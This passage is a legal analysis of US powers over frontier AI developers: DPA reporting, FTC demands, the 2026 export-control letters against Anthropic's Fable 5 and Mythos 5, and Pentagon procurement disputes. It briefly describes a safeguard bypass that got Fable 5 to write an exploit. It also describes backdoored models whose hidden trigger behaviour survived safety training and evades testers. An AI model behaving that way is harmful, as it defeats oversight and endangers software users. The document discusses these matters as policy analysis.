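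Critics also argue that the act exists to make sure industry can supply the national defense, and that asking whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons looks more like safety regulation. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defense to intervene in the economy. If a court saw the reports as the first stage of a licensing system, it might also apply the major questions doctrine.

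The wording of section 705 favors the government on the question of ongoing reporting. The section covers "reports" and "the keeping of such records," and it lets the president act by regulation, which usually applies until someone repeals it. The sentence from 2003 makes industry studies only one use of the power.

BIS also gave a reasonable national defense purpose for requiring the information. It explained that defense manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, signals equipment and cyber defense, so the government needed to know which American models would be available, how reliable they were, and how well their developers protected them from sabotage. The act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security.

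The question about dangerous capabilities was harder to defend. BIS argued that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who would use the models as weapons, and that test results would show whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures. This argument is strong for cyberattacks, which defense contractors face every day, but weaker for the order's last category, which covers any "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks.

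No court ruled on these issues before Trump revoked the order. A short, fixed list of questions for a dozen companies, with a stated defense purpose, would probably have survived a legal challenge, but the open-ended version was less likely to.

#### The compelled-speech objection

A developer could also argue that mandatory reports violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The developer's best precedent would be *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), from the federal appeals court that covers California. A California law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harm, and to give the state copies on request. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions about harmful content, and that keeping the reports confidential didn't change this.

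The government would reply that businesses routinely have to give agencies facts, for example in tax returns and reports on drug side effects. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected a First Amendment challenge by an investment manager that had to disclose its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The number of operations in a training run and the score on a completed test are similar facts.

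This reply is convincing for most of the information BIS wanted, but weaker for questions that ask a company to judge how dangerous its own model is. An agency could reduce the legal risk by asking for the test record and having its own staff judge the danger, which they might do more candidly than the company.

### Reporting a test, running a test and submitting a model

Neither the 2023 order's reporting duty nor the BIS proposal made companies run tests they hadn't already chosen to run. For example, if a developer had tested a trained model's hacking ability but not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the order required the developer to report the hacking results, but it could answer that it had no results for biology.

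A reporting duty could discourage testing, since a company that doesn't look for a problem has nothing to report. The effect was probably small in 2024, when the leading developers had already promised to test their models and had their own reasons to do so. But the duty is a poor way to get information from a developer that wants to avoid reporting.

Forcing the developer to run the biology test would require a different legal power, because the government would be directing the company's work, not just collecting its records. Making it submit the model to the Center would go further still. Section 705 mentions inspecting "property," so a government lawyer might argue that officials can inspect model weights by running the model. No court seems to have considered that argument. The argument isn't very persuasive, because "property" appears in a list with books, records and premises, which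 suggests an audit more than weeks of laboratory tests.

Reports can still help evaluators. If the Center knew when a company planned to begin a large training run, it could prepare suitable tests and ask for access before the release. It could also compare the company's results with its own. But a report usually reflects which tests the developer chose and how much effort it put into them, and the Center can't check either without access to the model.

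The same distinction applies to incident reporting. To make the Force's "not optional" statement legally binding, a president could have BIS issue a regulation under section 705 that has a defense purpose and clearly defines an incident. The regulation would face the objections above and depend on Congress renewing the act. Several bills in Congress would directly require developers to report incidents.

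### Foreign training runs on American cloud services

A foreign developer can avoid buying chips by renting them from an American cloud provider. In January 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. The main concern then was hackers who rented American servers to hide their attacks. Under Biden's 2023 order, cloud providers would also have to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

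In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to check customers' identities and report training runs. Providers would have had 15 days to report a run after learning of it, even if the customer had bought the service through a reseller. BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule. The revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction to require reports on training runs but did not affect Trump's order on identity checks.

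The legal basis for such a rule is fairly strong. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which expressly lets the president require people to keep records of transactions he regulates under the act and provide "complete information" about them under oath (50 U.S.C. 1702). The transactions here involve foreign customers, and the orders rested on a declared emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision against tariffs didn't remove the power to require reports.

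The practical problems are more serious. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but it often can't see what the customer is running on them. Training uses power and networks differently from other work, but the difference isn't always clear enough to identify the kind of model. A determined customer could split the work among several providers, rent through an American shell company or use chips in another country. Even a report that somebody had trained a large model would not show what the model could do. Under the proposal, the government would mainly have learned of developers that the Center had never heard of.

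### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its power to demand information has no expiry date, unlike the power under the Defense Production Act. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)), it can order most businesses to file "annual or special" reports about their "organization, business, conduct, practices, management," and relations with other companies. Banks and common carriers are among the exceptions.

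The FTC doesn't need to suspect a violation to use section 6(b). In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for reports from salt producers and held that an agency may investigate just to check that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must still be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. In the 1970s, the FTC required several hundred large manufacturers to report their finances every year by line of business, and an appeals court upheld the program. Section 6(b) may therefore be a safer basis for regular reporting than section 705.

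The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions, so the FTC often sends section 6(b) orders to nine or fewer. Nine orders would cover most frontier developers. The FTC has already asked companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta about the effects of chatbots on children, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* notes, citing Bloomberg.

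#### The investigation of 2026

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating leading AI developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agency sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and an FTC spokesperson later confirmed this (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

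Each FTC demand was more than 50 pages long. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. It planned to send demands to outside AI organizations later and to make top executives testify.

These were civil investigative demands, which the FTC issues under a different section of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) from the one for general reports. The FTC uses them to look for violations of particular laws, in this case mainly the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce the demand.

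A demand can cover test results that a developer never published. It can also cover an outside evaluator's records, even if the evaluator is a genuine nonprofit, which the FTC generally can't sue for unfair practices. This access may help investigators find out whether a company hid a known danger from its customers. But it could also make developers more careful about what they let evaluators write down, which would be harmful if that caution spread to the Center's voluntary agreements.

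FTC investigators can ask what a company tested and compare the answers with its advertising, but they have no general power to order new safety tests. A settlement, however, could require an AI developer to conduct regular evaluations. FTC privacy settlements have often required companies to get an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. To reach such a settlement, the FTC would first need a credible case that the company had broken the law. A dangerous model isn't automatically deceptive or unfair, particularly if its developer has been open about the danger.

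#### Presidential control of the FTC

Formally, the FTC is an independent agency. Under the FTC Act, the president can remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner over policy disagreements.

Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without citing any of these causes. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. When it heard the case that December, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with him. The commissioners' legal protection now depends on the Court's ruling in that case rather than on *Humphrey's Executor*.

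In practice the FTC works closely with the White House. A February 2025 executive order required independent agencies to submit major rules for White House review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. AI companies therefore have good reason to treat a demand from the FTC as a demand from the administration, and to wonder whether a dispute with the White House on another matter might lead to one.

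## Restricting a model through export controls

The Commerce Department's export powers go further than requirements to hand over information, which still let a developer sell its model. The department can forbid a company to supply something to certain people without a license. In June 2026, it used these powers against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

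### Licenses and exports

The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the act as the permanent statutory authority for the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. For most of the period between 1994 and 2018, no export statute was in force, and presidents kept the regulations in effect by declaring emergencies under IEEPA.

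BIS keeps a list of controlled commodities, software and technology. Whether a listed item needs a license depends mainly on where it is going. An unlisted item can also need a license if the buyer or the intended use worries the government, for example a foreign military intelligence service or a missile program. The company applies to BIS, which normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments before deciding. A company that exports without a required license risks a civil fine, even for an innocent mistake. A willful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

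The U.S. Code (2021) defines "export" mainly as either sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a deemed export because the regulations treat it as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons, but people on work or student visas do.

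Before June 2026, these rules would probably have applied to an AI model as follows:

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A developer sends unpublished weights to a data center in Canada | An export, which needs a license only if a rule or letter requires one |
| A developer in California lets an Indian engineer on a work visa copy unpublished weights | A deemed export to India, if the weights count as technology |
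| A developer posts weights for anyone to download | Outside the regulations, because the weights are published |
| A user in France sends prompts to a model on an American server | Not an export, according to BIS's published advice on cloud software |
| A French student in Boston does the same | Not a deemed export, since the student receives no source code and no weights |

### Letters to a single company

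BIS usually changes its requirements by publishing a rule, but ECRA also requires the commerce secretary to maintain a process for telling individual companies that they need a license (50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15)). BIS does this by sending the company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect when the company receives it. BIS doesn't publish these letters.

BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, for example, a letter stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a license, and BIS published a general rule in October. The letter kept Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips while officials wrote the rule, which is a good reason to have the tool. Investors learned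 of the letter only because Nvidia had to disclose it.

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a public rule on AI exports that would have limited chip sales by country and created a classification for model weights, 4E091. The classification covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS had also proposed for its reporting rule. Exporting these weights to most of the world would have required a license, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one.

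On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by the law firm Mayer Brown a year later, describes the change as a policy of non-enforcement, so the formal repeal may have come after the announcement. Even if the rule had survived, it would have applied to few of Anthropic's customers, because someone who types prompts into a chatbot never receives the model's weights.

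### The order against Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and provided Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m. in Washington; Anthropic disables both models that evening |
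| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 18 June | Four House members, two from each party, send Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter allows Mythos 5 for listed organizations |
| 30 June | A third letter withdraws the controls on both models, after 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

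The first letter required a license to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and got his last reply just before 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

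The second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, and to organizations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Fable 5 remained unavailable for another five days, until 1 July. For most of that time, the listed organizations could use Mythos 5 while the public couldn't use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. That arrangement makes some sense if the concern was who had access, but it also meant that officials were deciding which customers Anthropic could supply.

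In the third letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable "and future models," as quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The controls on two existing models had therefore led to commitments that also covered later ones. Lutnick said on social media that the two weeks of work had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access, along with staff and computing power to help them.

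### The finding behind the order and the Center's part

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

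The two sides disagree about what the report showed, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

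Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government doesn't seem to have published anything that contradicts the results. Officials may have had other evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with the company.

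It's hard to tell how much the Center contributed. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, although no law required approval. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the Center's function, according to S&P Global (2026).

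Kessler's answer suggests the Center supplied the evidence for the order. But Anthropic says the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Both statements could be true. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and the Center may have told the department how well the model could hack without recommending anything. The Center has published no findings on either question. Transformer's report that the Center's evaluations had little effect on the decision is consistent with both statements.

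Lutnick signed all three letters. Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter doesn't need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

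### Whether remote use is an export

The department's main legal problem was that most users send prompts to a server and never receive the model. Mondaq cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the agency's website in 2026. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the law, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

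The simplest of the government's three possible replies relies on the statute's text. The definition of "export" *includes* the two listed kinds of transaction, which leaves room for others, and it covers transmission "in any manner." BIS might be able to write a regulation on that basis, but its existing regulations don't treat remote use as an export, and a letter to one company can't amend them.

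Another reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving it access may be nearly as bad as giving it the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can, with effort, work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. BIS also said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The analogy is good, though distilling a leading model may be a bigger security problem than reverse engineering an ordinary program.

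Rozenshtein raises a third possibility, that the models' answers are the export. "Technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working exploit might qualify if it helps someone use controlled hacking software. This theory would fit a narrow order against certain kinds of output, but it fits Lutnick's letter badly, because a user in Spain who asked Fable 5 for a recipe was also cut off, and the letter didn't name any controlled item that the answers would help to develop.

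The department had a stronger legal case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who could copy or inspect the weights, because such access is close to an ordinary deemed export. Yet this restriction was among the first to be lifted. It also risked excluding some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817, and one regulation. The statute covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It lets the secretary impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required." An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

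The interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which describes an interagency process with a notice and comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, the four House members asked whether the department had followed this process. Kessler's testimony about the lack of interagency review suggests it hadn't. The government could answer that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for the full process. That is sensible policy, but Congress tied the controls to technology that agencies have already identified, when it could easily have written the statute to let interim controls take effect sooner.

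The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), doesn't depend on that process. It lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That concern was plausible for a model that finds unknown flaws in software. The word "diversion" in the regulation also helps the government, since a user in a friendly country could pass on what the model produced. But requiring a license for every foreign national in the world goes much further, and Mondaq calls that step unprecedented. Section 4817 also directs the secretary to consider end users and restricted countries when setting the level of a control.

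A narrower order could have avoided the argument about exports. ECRA separately lets the government control Americans' *activities* anywhere in the world if they relate to foreign military intelligence services, and BIS can send individual letters under that power too. Running a model for such a service is clearly an activity. Under such an order, Anthropic would have had to look for a small group of dangerous customers, which is difficult, but everyone else would have kept their access.

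### Published weights and free speech

Published model weights generally fall outside the Export Administration Regulations, which exclude software and technology available to the public without restrictions. This exclusion makes practical sense because nobody can recall the published copies, and Congress noted in the Export Control Reform Act that US controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective.

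Awkwardly, an AI company may need a license if it keeps its weights on its own servers and can cut off a misuser within seconds, but not if it releases them to everyone. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion because the public already had wide access to its software. That seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but could never obtain a copy.

BIS could narrow the exclusion by rule. It did this in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer or similar machine make a gun, so those files remain controlled even if posted online. A similar rule for model weights would have to take effect before the weights are published to do much good, and it would invite a First Amendment challenge.

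In the 1990s, the government required licenses to post encryption software on the internet, and several academics sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government had by then relaxed the rules, so neither case settled whether they were constitutional. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because no human can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court also let the government restrict a program because of what it does.

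The order against Anthropic raised a different question, whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's answers were speech. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from others, and the American users who lost access to Fable 5 might have invoked that right. The government would have replied that its letter didn't restrict American users.

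A statutory argument may be more promising. The emergency powers act, IEEPA, forbids the president to regulate the exchange of "informational materials" with foreigners. Judges relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Harvard Law Review treats the export regulations as lacking this limit. But section 4817, which Lutnick cited, doesn't allow the secretary to use it to control technology "described in section 1702(b)," the part of IEEPA that contains the limit. A company could therefore also raise the argument against an interim control. It might not win, because the limit doesn't cover some materials that export law controls for security reasons.

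### What a court could review

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment for new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything done under ECRA from both provisions. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that a similar exemption in the previous export law was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it, but Congress included the exemption in ECRA.

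A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or that an official acted entirely outside the law. The second kind of claim is very hard to win, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass." In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese shirt manufacturer made such a claim after BIS put it on a trade blacklist over forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company hadn't shown a clear violation of a specific command in the statute. So although *Loper Bright* requires judges to find the best reading of a statute, an export control order may survive even if it rests on a reading that isn't the best one.

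The strongest claim would probably concern the missing identification process. ECRA itself requires a notice and comment period for emerging technologies, so the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't remove it. A judge could see that requirement as the kind of specific command that the shirt manufacturer couldn't find.

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes Legion's argument that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and IEEPA. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers said the case "was never just about Legion," in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis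 Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, but the dismissal left the legal questions unanswered.

Anthropic could also have ignored the letter and defended itself when the government sought penalties. Few executives would risk prison to test a legal definition in court, especially when their company had confidentially filed to go public.

### An export control used to stop a release

The security case for the order is serious. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards kept anyone with a Fable 5 account from using that ability. An official who hears on a Friday that a trusted company has bypassed them can't be sure over the weekend how serious the bypass is, and a foreign intelligence service could do a lot with a few days of access. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused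 when the administration first asked it to act, a letter was the fastest legal instrument available.

This supports a pause of several days better than one of 18 days. Officials had technical discussions with Anthropic almost daily from the start, and checking whether older models could do the same things shouldn't have taken long. The pause also hurt security. Defenders in allied countries lost a tool, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the pause.

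The order was also poorly suited to the danger. A criminal in Ohio could have used the jailbreak as easily as one in Minsk, but export law does not cover an American using an American model at home. The letter stopped domestic use only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. A developer that verified its customers' identities could respond to the next letter by blocking only foreigners, which would leave Americans able to use both the model and the jailbreak. Developers now have a commercial reason to build these identity checks.

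Critics also objected to the procedure. Hoefer warns that one-off decisions can become something like a rule before anyone has designed one. Other developers didn't know what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Some observers suspected retaliation because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all. When one of Meeks's Republican colleagues asked about BIS's priorities, Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security."

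When asked what would make the next developer come forward under the voluntary framework, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." The threat can work even if its legal basis is weak, as long as no company is willing to challenge it.

Existing regulations give BIS a more orderly option. It can put a new technology in a temporary category, known as 0Y521, by publishing a description of what the category covers. It did this in January 2020 for software that uses AI to analyze satellite images, and asked for public comments at the same time. A Mondaq article suggests the same approach for AI models, with public technical thresholds. Companies would then know which models the government is worried about, and the Center could help write the thresholds. But publishing a description of a model wouldn't make remote use of it an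 export, so BIS would still need a new regulation or an act of Congress to restrict the use of models that stay on American servers.

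## Using federal purchasing as leverage

When a developer wants to sell to the government, federal agencies can write demands into the contract that they have no power to impose on developers in general. These can include tests before the agency accepts a model, documents about how it was made, and terms on how the agency may use it. In March 2026 the Defense Department went further and used procurement law to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, after the company refused two of the uses the department wanted.

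### What a buyer can demand

The classic case on the government's freedom as a buyer is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). Steel companies had sued over minimum wages that the labor secretary set for federal suppliers. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to sue, because the government, like a private business, can choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Congress has since limited this freedom with rules on competition and on excluding contractors, and the Constitution limits it too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler said he had lost his county contract for criticizing the county's board, and the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors against such retaliation.

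The Pentagon's use of Claude before the dispute shows how much testing a customer can do. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a facility security clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model Anthropic supplied, using prompts that imitated real tasks, before approving it for operations. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. The Center has to negotiate for similar access under its voluntary agreements.

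A purchasing condition becomes harder to defend the less it relates to the product being bought. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a law that lets presidents set policy for economical and efficient purchasing. Several federal appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded that power, although one disagreed, and he withdrew the requirement before the Supreme Court could decide. A clause letting the Center test a model that an agency is buying would be legally safe, but requiring contractors to submit every model they planned to release to the public would look much more like regulation, and developers could cite the vaccine cases against it.

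### The ordinary route

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, tells agencies what to ask for when they buy AI. Under two of its memoranda from April 2025, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't inspect the model itself can test it by sending it questions and studying the answers. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on the government's nonpublic data without consent.

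A third memorandum, from December 2025, carries out a presidential order against "woke AI." It requires contracts for language models to include standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and has agencies collect documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limitations. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. These documents are useful to evaluators, but the memorandum mainly addresses political bias, which is largely unrelated to security risks such as a model helping someone hack a power grid.

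The April memoranda don't apply to national security systems. A June 2026 national security memorandum contains separate provisions for AI vendors. Like the budget office's memoranda, it instructs agencies, so its terms bind a vendor only through a contract.

The Center's role in ordinary purchasing comes from the memorandum of understanding it signed with the General Services Administration (GSA) in March 2026. The agreement supports evaluations for USAi, which GSA describes as a platform where agencies can try out models before making procurement decisions. More than 25 agencies were using the platform by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026). The Center is to provide tools and methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on testing. NIST says the tests will cover performance, security and functionality in the work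 federal employees actually do.

The Center asks different questions about frontier models. A model could summarize benefit claims accurately, keep the data secure and still be dangerous if a hacker used it. The agreement also gives the Center no rights against a developer, since both parties to it are federal agencies. Any leverage belongs to GSA, which could refuse to list a model whose developer won't allow tests.

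A few weeks earlier, GSA had shown how quickly it could remove a supplier when it suspended all of Anthropic's models from USAi on 27 February, the same day President Trump told agencies to stop using them.

### What Anthropic refused

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil hub. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

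Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

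At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### The two statutes

Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different procurement law. The laws look similar, but differences in their wording decided the cases.

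| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" information technology products |
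| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, after officials report a significant supply chain risk |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone if the need is urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, including which less intrusive measures were considered | Yes |
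| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |

Hegseth invoked the urgency exception in section 4713, so Anthropic had no chance to respond first. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received the letter on 4 March but the determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that section 3252 targets hidden sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

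She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps. Neither the record nor the six identical letters to congressional committees discussed less intrusive measures. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished the four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here."

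Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. Lin also concluded that they had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

The government's technical argument changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government didn't rebut that evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that any AI supplier could try that, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

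Testing is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. In 2024, Anthropic's own researchers trained models that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behavior. A tester who doesn't know the cue could easily miss it. This is a reason to test all suppliers more thoroughly, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out one.

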